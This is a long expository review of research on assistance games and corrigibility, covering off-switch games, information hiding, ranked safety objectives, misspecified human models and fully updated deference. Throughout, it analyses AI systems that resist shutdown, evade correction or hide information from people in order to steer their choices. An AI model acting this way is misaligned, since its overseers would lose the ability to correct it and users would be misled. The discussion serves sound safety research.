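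### Why an assistant might hide information

An assistant can also change how much the person knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an assistant that shares a person's goals would ever give her less information than it could. The paper defines an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her strictly more information.

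The assistant may get a better result by changing what the human sees, because what she sees affects what she does. This can happen when the assistant cannot tell her what it knows, cannot ask what she wants, or cannot rely on her to use information well.

Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it has no way to tell her, so it hides the incompatible ones. Any version she then picks from the list works. Hiding an entry removes information when considered alone, but if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than by single actions, some optimal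 pair of policies always avoids it.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. For example, suppose a user is choosing between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built around GPUs and only a little about the brand of processor. The assistant will later have to choose for her between a GPU machine and one that relies on an ordinary processor, so it makes one of the current computers look like a GPU machine and watches which she picks. This leaves her less informed, even when the assistant's whole policy is considered. The incentive disappears if she and the assistant can communicate freely.

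The third reason is human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual tells her which setting is right and how much it is worth, while a summary tells her only which is right. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual makes her choose the wrong setting more often when the right one is worth 1, and this outweighs the benefit when it is worth 7, because she rarely chooses wrongly in that case even with the summary.

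All three assistants act for the person's benefit because they share her reward. Emmons and colleagues conclude that interference is not always bad. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely each possibility is. The filtered list is the most clearly benign, since it leaves her better informed. The summary does her little harm if she can open the manual when she wants it. The disguised computer is harder to defend, because a user who trusts the display will believe something false. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose their interference and let users override it.

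They also found that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with an optimally acting person's observations. In one example, the assistant turns error logging back on before installing software, so the user will know whether the installation worked. By contrast, training on human ratings can reward a system for hiding its errors.

One simulation shows that an assistant can leave every decision to a person and still determine what she decides by hiding information from her. A simulated person chose among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers, one of which only she could see. The assistant could see the other number for two of the products, and it could hide some of her numbers from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many as it could, which in effect made the choice for her. As she became more rational, the loss from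 hiding her numbers grew.

### Making deference an objective of its own

In all of these games, the assistant defers only when deferring serves the reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. The assistant has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's decision. Waiting scores +1, while acting without asking or shutting itself off scores −1.
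2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Send only true messages.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights so unequal that no gain on the other objectives can make up for failing to wait. If task rewards lie between −5 and 5 and every irreversible act incurs the full penalty, weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. On the first objective, waiting then scores 46 points more than acting. Acting can gain at most 45 points over waiting from truthfulness, caution and the task combined, and it can't gain any on the second objective, because waiting leaves the switch intact.

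In the file-deletion game, this assistant would ask about legacy code as well as modern code. Without messages, the average payoff would fall from 1.75 to 1. But Nayebi's version allows messages, and an assistant that told the person which code it had would raise the average to 2. The proof of deference doesn't depend on what each player knows or how often the person errs, so giving her more information can no longer make the assistant defer less.

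A perfectly corrigible assistant can still leave people worse off, so Nayebi's proof that the person gains, or at least does not lose, also assumes that she is vigilant, meaning that she switches the assistant off whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue is worse than stopping it. The proof that the assistant defers to her does not require this competence. This is a real gain in safety over the original game, where a careless person could lose the power to stop the assistant. With Nayebi's assistant, she may get bad results but keeps that power. The drawback is that the assistant would also defer to the toddler in the self-driving car.

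Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to objectives that the assistant has learned imperfectly, but an assistant that cares about later rounds might break a rule now to score more later. The theorem excludes this by requiring each safety margin to be larger than anything the assistant could gain in the future. The margin for caution is at most the fourth weight. The largest future gain is 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that always exceeds 4.5 times the fourth weight, where γ is the discount factor. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, so that reward one round later counts for less than a tenth as much. The theorem doesn't cover an assistant that plans a hundred rounds ahead, like the one in Freedman and Gleave's game.

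Whether this repairs the programme depends on which part of it one wants to keep. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes CIRL as making a machine's uncertainty about its objective a design principle, with the person as the source of that objective. Nayebi's assistant would wait even if it were certain what the person wanted, and it departs from Russell's first principle because satisfying human preferences is no longer its only objective. Nayebi therefore abandons the programme's central explanation of why a machine would accept correction, but not the rest of the programme. The fifth objective could itself be an assistance game, in which the assistant learns what the person wants and asks when it is unsure. Its deference would then no longer depend on how well it had learned what the person wants.

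The proposal by Benavoli and colleagues to give shutdown instructions absolute priority falls in between. They model shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the person's instruction is part of what she communicates to the assistant. The assistant still serves only her preferences, as Russell's first principle requires, but uncertainty is no longer its reason for obeying. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) moves further from CIRL, with a method for turning nearly any goal, including goals unrelated to human preferences, into a version that accepts changes through designated channels.

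Gleave, commenting on his post with Freedman, describes CIRL and strict corrigibility as two extremes. Under CIRL, the assistant aims to get the person as much reward as possible, while under strict corrigibility it aims never to do the wrong thing, even when its model is mistaken. He thinks real systems need some of each and that no good theory yet combines them. Nayebi's ranking is one attempt to combine them, but it requires designers to specify several objectives correctly, the kind of task assistance games were meant to avoid. "Wait for approval" is far easier to specify than everything a person wants, though "irreversible" and "true" are harder to specify than "wait for approval". In the 2025 version of the paper, Nayebi calls the framework implementable and suggests ways to measure each objective in current language models. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi cautions that the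 results are not a "turn-key solution" for such models.

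## What happens when the assistant's model of people is wrong

The assistants in these games may know little about what a person wants, but they are right about everything else, including the rules, the range of rewards she might have and how often she makes mistakes. Designers want an off switch largely because they may have got these things wrong. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, yet the theorems about deference assume that the assistant's beliefs are sound.

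The off-switch theorem allows for a badly misjudged prior, as in the hotel example, but Carey's objection concerns errors that make the assistant rule out the truth. If a mistake in the code leaves the assistant certain that a harmful action is good, the person has a reason to press the switch, but the same mistake gives the assistant a reason to ignore her.

### A sign error

In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person orders one of them, and the assistant treats her order as evidence about θ before it decides. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the assistant believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The assistant does not know such an error is possible.

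| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value the faulty assistant expects | 2 | 54 |

The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it expects at least 2 from it either way. Teaching it the true θ would not help, since if it knew θ was 1, it would expect 54 from the action. The error does no harm when θ is 0. The error occurs with θ equal to 1 in 5% of games, and in those games the action loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person cannot make the game worth playing. Even if she always orders the action that is really better, she averages −1.05.

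Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the assistant has started the risky course but before any harm occurs. The faulty assistant ignores her. It expects continuing to be worth 2 or 54, so it believes shutdown is not her best choice under any value of θ. It also assumes that she picks an action at random less than 1% of the time, and it takes the order for one of these random actions. Since they are equally likely whatever θ is, the assistant learns nothing about θ from the order.

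The result changes if programmers hard-code the assistant to shut down whenever the person tells it to. She can order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it is about to take the risky one anyway. She then gets 1 from a working assistant and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. She could raise this average to 1.45 by allowing the risky action when θ is 0. The hard-coded rule works because it does not depend on the reward function, which contains the error.

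In Carey's later variants, a faulty assistant with hard-coded obedience avoids the state in which the button works. A large reward for shutdown makes even a working assistant switch itself off, and a reward that only compensates for shutdown fails if avoiding the button brings a slight benefit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the research, describes it in the announcement *New paper* as four scenarios in which CIRL violates the four conditions for corrigibility. But only the refusal to shut down involves an assistant that only learns and serves the person's reward. The other failures occur after Carey adds hard-coded obedience.

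The example also depends on the assistant giving the sign error no probability. Suppose instead that the faulty assistant gives the correct formula a probability of 0.5%, and that the person picks at random among three actions 1% of the time. When she orders a shutdown, the assistant's probability that the correct formula holds and θ is 1 rises from 0.25% to about 43%. The assistant then estimates that continuing is worth about −5.4, so in this case a small doubt about its formula is enough to make it defer and shut down.

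Carey would answer that designers have to think of the right thing to doubt. A wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar trouble, and an assistant protected against all such errors would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter. No computer can reason over every possible world and set of values, so designers will have to use shortcuts, each of which may contain its own error.

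Carey therefore wants a shutdown module that overrides the assistant's other decisions and is small and simple enough for programmers to verify. The assistant should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL, so the paper does not reject the framework. But it does not provide such a system, and its own variants show how hard it is to remove the incentive to bypass the module.

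### Too obedient or not obedient enough

Carey adapted the game from *Should Robots be Obedient?*, in which Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, studied a wider range of errors. In each round of their simulations, a noisily rational person orders one of ten actions, and the assistant decides whether to comply. Every action has ten features, and θ contains the weight she gives each feature. The assistant estimates θ from her orders so far and takes the action that scores best under that estimate. The researchers recorded how often it obeyed and how much more reward it earned than an assistant that always obeys.

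An assistant with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than one that always obeys. If she makes mistakes, it does better, because it can learn what she wants and decline orders that don't help her get it. If the model is wrong, how well the assistant does depends on the error and on how it estimates θ. An ideal Bayesian assistant averages over all the values of θ it considers possible. A simpler assistant uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the single value of θ that makes her orders most probable.

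| Error | What happens |
|---|---|
| The model omits features she cares about | The assistant obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys |
| The model includes features she does not care about | The assistant obeys more than it would with the true model, and still does better than one that always obeys |
| The model has the wrong β, with a maximum-likelihood estimate | The assistant's actions do not change |
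| The model has the wrong β, with the ideal Bayesian method | The assistant's actions can change |

Omitting features is so damaging because this kind of assistant follows an order only if some θ it considers would make the ordered action the best one. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the only two features in the model. No set of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others. A person who orders it must have a reason that the model omits, and the assistant will never comply. Similarly, no θ that Carey's faulty assistant considers makes shutting down the best action, so it doesn't follow the shutdown order. Extra features let the assistant account for more orders, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

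The paper also proposes a way for the assistant to detect missing features, called policy mixing. The assistant obeys every order during a trial period, which lasts ten rounds in the simulations. It checks whether it would have followed each of those orders if that order had been its only evidence. An assistant that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate should nearly always pass this test, so if it fails too often, it concludes that its model is missing something and obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this assistant did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they were not.

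In Carey's counterexample, a person repeatedly orders a good action instead of a bad one, but the assistant's model treats the two as a single action. Whenever the assistant decides on that action, it carries out the bad version. Her orders always fit the model, so the assistant passes its own test, stops deferring and does the bad thing indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the assistant would permanently ignore shutdown orders. Milli and colleagues designed the test to catch missing features, not this kind of failure, but an assistant can't use a test like this to find a distinction its model can't express.

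### People who teach and people who don't

CIRL adds another way to misread people, because its optimal policy pairs rely on the person choosing her actions partly to inform the assistant. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person pedagogic if she does this and literal if she just does the task. An assistant can interpret her actions either as lessons or as ordinary behaviour, and Milli and Dragan ask which interpretation is safer when the assistant doesn't know which kind of person it is watching.

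In their example, an assistant watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the assistant initially thought it equally likely that grass was allowed or forbidden. The chance that grass is allowed falls to one in three if the assistant assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic. Mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one can therefore make the assistant certain of something false, while the opposite mistake leaves it less certain than it could be.

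Milli and Dragan prove that in every game where the two players share a payoff, mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one is never worse than the opposite mistake. They define each assistant as the best reply to the person it expects, and a pedagogic person as someone who does at least as well with the literal assistant as a literal person would. A pedagogic person and a literal assistant therefore do at least as well as two literal players. Two literal players in turn do at least as well as a literal person and a pedagogic assistant, because the literal assistant is the best reply to a literal person.

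Milli and Dragan tested this on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the player two points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would see those moves. Milli and Dragan had simulated assistants guess from the moves which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic assistant did worse with literal people than the literal assistant did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

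This was surprising because cognitive scientists had fitted the pedagogic model to human data and it predicted behaviour fairly well. Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In a simulation with that mixture of people, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, but this was still above the literal assistant's. Milli and Dragan therefore infer that real people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal assistant handles these departures better.

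Making the human model more accurate may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two possible rewards and three possible actions, where one model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that another does but is worse at recovering the rewards behind them. It gives the true rewards a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the other model. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second figure, but its conclusion is correct.) The better predictor gains its advantage on an action that only one of the two rewards could explain, so both models already infer the reward correctly from it. The other model is better on the one ambiguous action, which is the only place the assistant needs help. Milli and Dragan warn against replacing the problem of specifying an objective with the perhaps harder problem of specifying a human.

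Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a literal assistant can be impossible to steer. In their block-building task, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the assistant each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants A puts her block at the side, but someone who wants B might do the same, so the literal assistant only doubles its odds on A. If it started more than two-thirds sure of B, it still considers B more likely, puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. She could not have prevented this, because putting her block on top would only have confirmed B. A pedagogic assistant reasons that anyone who wanted B would have started on top to make that clear, so it treats the side block as a signal for A, however sure of B it was before.

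They argue that this responsiveness is valuable whether or not the assistant's model of the person is accurate. But in their own example, it leads to more mistakes with literal people. A literal person who wants B starts at the side half the time, and the pedagogic assistant then builds A. Suppose 80% of people want B, everyone is literal and the assistant's prior is correct. The pedagogic assistant gets 40% of the shapes wrong, while the literal one gets 20% wrong. The pedagogic assistant gives people more control if they know the signalling convention, but worse help if they don't. The formal results also cover only the limit of perfectly rational players, in games where sending a signal doesn't reduce the payoff.

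### Whether small errors stay small

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that either can happen. The paper measures the model's error by its KL divergence from real behaviour, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

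Hong and colleagues prove that, in any task with a continuous range of actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assistant's model, in every state and for every possible reward, and still cause the assistant to infer the wrong reward. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters can exceed half its maximum possible value. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

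The positive result requires behaviour to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive to the person does not become attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the human model and the person's actual behaviour, where c measures how strongly log-concave the behaviour is, so halving the divergence halves this limit.

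In Hong and colleagues' tests with simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, small model errors produced small reward errors. The researchers also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assistant's model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but they were moving the model straight towards the behaviour that generated the data, and researchers who don't know the right answer may not improve a model so directly. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates their condition, and they warn that someone who relies on the limit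 where the condition fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

Later work is more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no continuous human model, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee a roughly correct reward, however small the error in predicted behaviour. They measure reward error by comparing how two reward functions rank courses of action, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1. They object to using the distance between parameters because a reward function and its exact opposite are close together if both are scaled down far enough, even though they rank courses of action in opposite orders.

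This measure can exaggerate the harm because it ignores how much the person cares. A noisily rational person who slightly prefers paperclips behaves almost the same as one who slightly prefers staples, so a tiny modelling error can lead the assistant to mistake one for the other. The measure counts this mistake as a complete reversal of the person's preferences, though acting on it may do them very little harm.

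Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small error about the person's discount factor, or about how her actions affect the world, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This can happen when rewards cancel out over time. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 1,000 now and a loss of 1,111 one step later are together worth almost nothing. At 0.91 they amount to a loss of 11, which would outweigh ordinary rewards of 1 or 2. Few people's preferences are likely to have this form. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might recover some guarantees by excluding such rewards in advance, but the designers would have to be sure they had not also excluded the true reward.

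An error in β, by contrast, does not harm reward inference in their analysis, as it did not for the maximum-likelihood assistant of Milli and colleagues. It still matters for shutdown, because the assistant in the off-switch game compares its own chance of being wrong with the person's. If it overestimates how noisy her choices are, it may learn her preferences correctly and still stop asking her.

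Errors about the kind of irrationality do more damage than errors about its degree. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared several kinds of irrationality and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired inference far more than the differences among the irrationalities did. In one of their examples, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she has not noticed a larger one further away. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. Psychology can supply better models, but Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), expect that no realistic model will be completely free of misspecification.

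### Does this method fail worse than others?

Adam Gleave accepts that misspecification is a real problem. But in a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, he points out that "every method can fail if you implement it wrongly" and that some methods are more fragile than others. A hard-coded switch can also have a bug, so Carey's example is a weak argument if it shows only that a programmer can break an assistance game with a misplaced sign.

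Carey's example is stronger as an argument about which failures occur together. If the hard-coded switch in Carey's game fails 1% of the time, independently of the sign error, a disaster requires both faults, and its contribution to the average falls from −2.5 to −0.025. An assistant that defers only because of its beliefs about the reward has no separate safeguard, since the sign error that causes the bad plan also stops it from responding to the shutdown order. The example also meets Shah's later request that critics say exactly how a wrong model will make the machine misbehave.

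A separate switch helps only if the assistant leaves it alone, and a capable assistant with the wrong reward may not. Carey and Everitt compare CIRL with two older proposals for removing the incentive to interfere. Utility indifference compensates the assistant for being shut down, but the assistant may still build helpers that cannot be shut down. Causal indifference has the assistant prepare for a shutdown order while ignoring its own influence on whether the order comes. This addresses the problem of helpers but gives the assistant no reason to keep the person properly informed. Carey and Everitt conclude that no existing algorithm makes a system accept correction in all the plausible toy examples. They propose one that does so in theory, but its constraints refer to the person's true utility function, and they acknowledge that a corrigible system is supposed to withstand errors in that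 function.

A machine with a fixed objective, the design Russell wants to replace, is no safer against Carey's error. Given the same wrong formula, it too would take the risky action and ignore the order to stop, even if the programmer had been unsure about the formula and picked the wrong version. An assistance game at least lets designers give the assistant some of their doubts to act on, and as the 0.5% calculation shows, very little doubt may be enough. But it still protects less against this error than a working off switch that does not depend on the reward.

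Designers could use both, and Carey's proposal to describe a verified module within CIRL amounts to this. Milli and colleagues also favour assistants that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but want them to err towards obedience for now. Gleave prefers an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as it expects to be. He gives the example of an assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, it may conclude that the user is biased against admitting to such plain tastes. Further requests for chocolate would not correct the assistant, because it would explain each one the same way.

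## Whether deference survives once the assistant has finished learning

The assistant in Gleave's example keeps serving vanilla because it no longer treats its user's requests as evidence. Any assistant that defers out of uncertainty may end up in a similar position, since learning what people want removes its reason for letting them correct it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference, where "fully updated" means that the assistant has learned everything it can about its goal.

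### The argument step by step

The article *Problem of fully updated deference* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the standard version of the argument.

1. An uncertain assistant defers to people because they know something about its goal that it does not.
2. The assistant must therefore believe that what people do depends on what the true goal is. Otherwise it could learn nothing from seeing them reach for the off switch.
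3. If people's behaviour depends on the true goal, the assistant can learn the goal by observing them.
4. Once it has learned all it can, people have nothing more to tell it, and it has no further reason to defer.
5. From then on it pursues whatever goal its learning rule has led it to. If that goal is wrong, the assistant will resist correction just as a machine with a fixed objective would.

In the article's example, an assistant considers three goals equally likely, and no single outcome is close to ideal for all of them. It starts pursuing the first goal, sees its programmers move towards the off switch, and infers that the goal must be the second or the third. It could carry on anyway, switch to either of the other goals, aim for a compromise between them, or shut down and leave people to pursue what they want.

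Suppose an outcome designed for the true goal scores 100 and one designed for the other remaining goal scores 0. Guessing between the goals then averages 50. If the best compromise scores 55 and people would score 70 by themselves, the assistant does best to shut down. It defers because people know which goal to pursue, even though it is much better than they are at achieving a known goal.

But the assistant has a sixth option, which is to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If it expects this to be worth 95, it will not shut down for an expected value of 70. It still needs people's knowledge, but it can get it without giving up control.

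The assistant can foresee all this before it has learned anything, so the problem may arise early. Freedman and Gleave's hundred-round game has the same structure, but its disobedience benefits the person because the assistant correctly interprets what she tells it next. Disobedience is dangerous when an assistant stays on to learn and then learns the wrong thing.

Arbital goes further and concludes that a sufficiently intelligent assistant will be exactly as corrigible as one that had its final goal from the start. This seems too strong. Unlike a machine with a fixed objective, an assistant that is still learning has reasons to ask questions and avoid irreversible actions. But both have reasons to keep running and to resist reprogramming, because an assistant that expects to learn its goal by one rule will object if its programmers try to replace that rule.

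Designers might try to keep the assistant uncertain by making it believe it can never find out which goal is right. This conflicts with the second step, because an assistant that can learn nothing from people has no reason to defer to them. Such an assistant would eventually average over the goals it could not rule out and pursue the average as if it were a fixed objective.

Designers want an assistant that reasons about itself as they do. They think its values may be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including the evidence that they want to shut it down. But an assistant that treats their wish to shut it down as evidence will update on it and then trust the updated belief. The article compares the problem to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. Death, who predicts people's choices almost perfectly, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus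 or Aleppo, so any decision he reaches gives him a reason to reverse it. The assistant would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal would be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. No existing theory shows how to build such an assistant. Nayebi avoids the difficulty by ranking deference above the task, so that deference does not depend on uncertainty.

On this account, an assistant that learns the right goal is not a problem. If researchers could write a learning rule that reliably led to that goal, they could let the assistant improve itself at any speed. They want corrigibility because they don't know how to write such a rule.

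### Confident and wrong

An assistant can finish learning and still be wrong. For example, suppose an assistant watches someone choose between A and B twenty times. It assumes that people choose what they prefer 90% of the time, and at first it considers either preference equally likely. The person prefers B, but out of habit she picks A twelve times and B eight times.

Each choice of A is nine times as likely from someone who prefers A as from someone who prefers B, so it multiplies the odds that the person prefers A by nine. Each choice of B divides those odds by nine. Eight of the choices of A cancel the eight choices of B, and the remaining four leave the odds at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1.

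The assistant is about to serve A when she objects. It treats her objection as 90% reliable, like everything else she does, so the odds that she wants A fall to 729 to 1 and it serves A anyway. If she objects by reaching for the off switch, it has little reason to let her, because it thinks she is far more likely to be mistaken than it is. It would still stop if it thought the harm of serving A to someone who wants B was more than 729 times the good of serving A to someone who wants A.

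Her fourth objection would bring the odds back to even, and a fifth would tip them towards B. But if her habits don't change, every twenty further choices would cancel out four objections. To shift the odds towards B, she would have to object more than once for every five choices the assistant observed. After 200 choices and no objections, the odds in favour of A would be about 10³⁸ to 1.

The assistant starts with even odds on B, the true hypothesis, and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Its one mistake is about how her choices reveal her preferences, and it repeats that mistake with each new observation.

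### Russell and Yudkowsky

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to start a debate between the two camps and published the result in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), with comments from Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Alexander illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People who want to switch it off appeal to its uncertainty, telling it that if it lets them take over, whatever they make will at least be the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, and no longer needs them.

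Russell objects that this AI is completely certain of something completely false, "which should never happen". It could be that certain only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every goal except coloured paperclips. A proper assistant would start from a weak prior and converge gradually, acting cautiously, asking permission and continuing to observe as it did so.

Yudkowsky answers that an assistant can stop learning before it is certain. It will stop when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, or when gathering that evidence would take more resources than it is worth. He worries that, under any learning rule people know how to state, the average of the goals the assistant still considers possible will then be far from what people value, and that maximizing that average would destroy everything they care about.

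Russell also responds to the sixth option. He treats staying on to observe as one more action, which might be harmful if, say, the assistant were using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line. As in the off-switch game, the assistant would therefore ask first unless it was sure the person would agree. If staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem.

This works if the assistant understands her answer. When a rational person refuses to let it observe, an assistant with a correct model of her infers that even observing would do more harm than good, and it shuts down. The "wait" reply fixed the problem in the hundred-round game in much the same way. But an assistant that gives odds of 6,561 to 1 in favor of the wrong preference would conclude that her refusal was probably a mistake.

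Russell then supposes that the assistant ends up with a slightly wrong goal, one whose pursuit would still give people 99.9% of the best achievable value. They would probably be far better off than through their own efforts. This is true, but Russell is defining a small error by its consequences, and Yudkowsky doubts that the errors in any known learning rule would be small in that sense. An assistant's goal might match a person's in 99.9% of everyday situations and still favour a disaster, because a powerful optimizer looks for extreme outcomes that nobody has had a chance to choose or reject.

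Russell and Yudkowsky partly agree about learning rules. Alexander had complained that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because designers must write down how to infer people's preferences instead of the preferences themselves. Russell compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Someone who writes a square-root algorithm and proves it correct, instead of guessing the answer, has made real progress. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning people's preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denies that this helps with shutdown. A perfect rule would produce what he calls an aligned sovereign, an AI that people can safely leave in charge. But he argues that if the programmers had missed one line of code, the AI would not let them add it afterwards.

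Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky is right if an assistant could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise. The habit example suggests that this could happen even without the absurd prior that Russell attributes to MIRI's example.

### Is this really an objection to uncertainty?

Ivan Vendrov, an alignment researcher, found that almost none of his colleagues considered uncertainty about the objective a promising approach, and that they most often cited fully updated deference as the reason. He thinks this is a weak reason. In Arbital's example, the assistant considers three goals, none of which is the true human goal. Every supporter of assistance games would agree that the assistant must give the true goal a probability above zero, so Vendrov treats its absence as a separate problem and asks what remains of the objection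 when it is included.

The assistant then refuses to shut down because it believes shutting down would be bad for the person. If the belief is true, she is better off when it refuses. If the belief is false, the assistant has made a mistake. Vendrov expects more capable systems to make fewer mistakes, so the problem should shrink.

Vendrov considers two ways a capable system might still have false beliefs. One is an error in its code, as in Carey's game, but he points out that this could defeat almost any approach to alignment. The other, which he takes more seriously, is that companies compete to build systems that get things done, so they may select for effective action over accurate belief. An assistant that carefully tracks its uncertainty might be safer but lose in the market. Vendrov would like critics to make that argument directly, since it has little to do with deference.

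One reader replied that what the assistant counts as a mistake depends partly on the learning rule its designers gave it, so by its own standards it may be making no mistake. More intelligence would not help the assistant in the habit example, because 6,561 to 1 is the right answer to the question its designers set. Vendrov's condition doesn't help either, because the true preference started with a probability of one half.

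Vendrov suggests that an assistant could in principle give some probability to every goal that a computer program can describe. Another reader asked how such an assistant would update. It would need to know how likely a given camera image or spoken sentence is under each goal. That requires a model of the human, which a list of possible goals does not provide, however long it is. In the habit example, the error is in this model.

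The researcher Paul Christiano explains why critics will not set misspecification aside as Vendrov does. Many of them have more or less accepted that the prior will be wrong, or that no amount of data would be enough to identify human values. They became interested in corrigibility because it seemed to let people survive a mistake in specifying values. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty does not provide this protection. Somebody still has to design a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited data, which is the task the critics had hoped to avoid.

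Christiano thinks one could still be optimistic for two reasons. The assistant might take so long to finish learning that people had solved the problem by then, or the other difficulties of learning values might turn out to be manageable. As Christiano understands him, Russell takes a view of this kind. Russell accepts that inferring people's goals may be hard even with unlimited data, but hopes that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that the best current model of people is always good enough for the systems then in use. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a short-term stopgap, or if AI automates much of the cognitive science.

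He is also less worried than some supporters about the failures that uncertainty about the objective is supposed to prevent. People's wish not to be killed is among the most obvious facts about human preferences, so an AI that killed everyone would probably not do so because it was unsure of that wish. Uncertainty about the objective would then not have prevented the catastrophe.

Vendrov replied that perhaps they differed only over how to explain the problem. He thinks it is clearer to tell supporters of assistance games that inferring goals from behaviour is hard and that models of humans are wrong, because the concept of corrigibility comes from outside the CIRL framework. Both accept that the approach works only if the learning procedure does. Vendrov is right that the difficulty is not specific to uncertainty, but the critics only need to show that uncertainty does not remove it.

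### A patient assistant with little room for error

Rohin Shah is not troubled by the conclusion that a good assistant would sometimes refuse to shut down. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents who care about the toddler will not kill themselves. He also accepts that an assistant will eventually act as if it had a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because a designer is likely to leave out most of what matters, but an assistant can spend a very long time finding out what matters.

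Shah illustrates this with a superintelligent assistant that has billions of years to improve the universe. A delay of a thousand years uses up at most about a millionth of that time, so it is worthwhile if it reveals a fact with more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that follows. Such an assistant would not take drastic action on a guess if it could still learn more.

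His argument explicitly excludes misspecification. Patience helps an assistant that lacks information, but the assistant in the habit example becomes more confident in its error the longer it observes.

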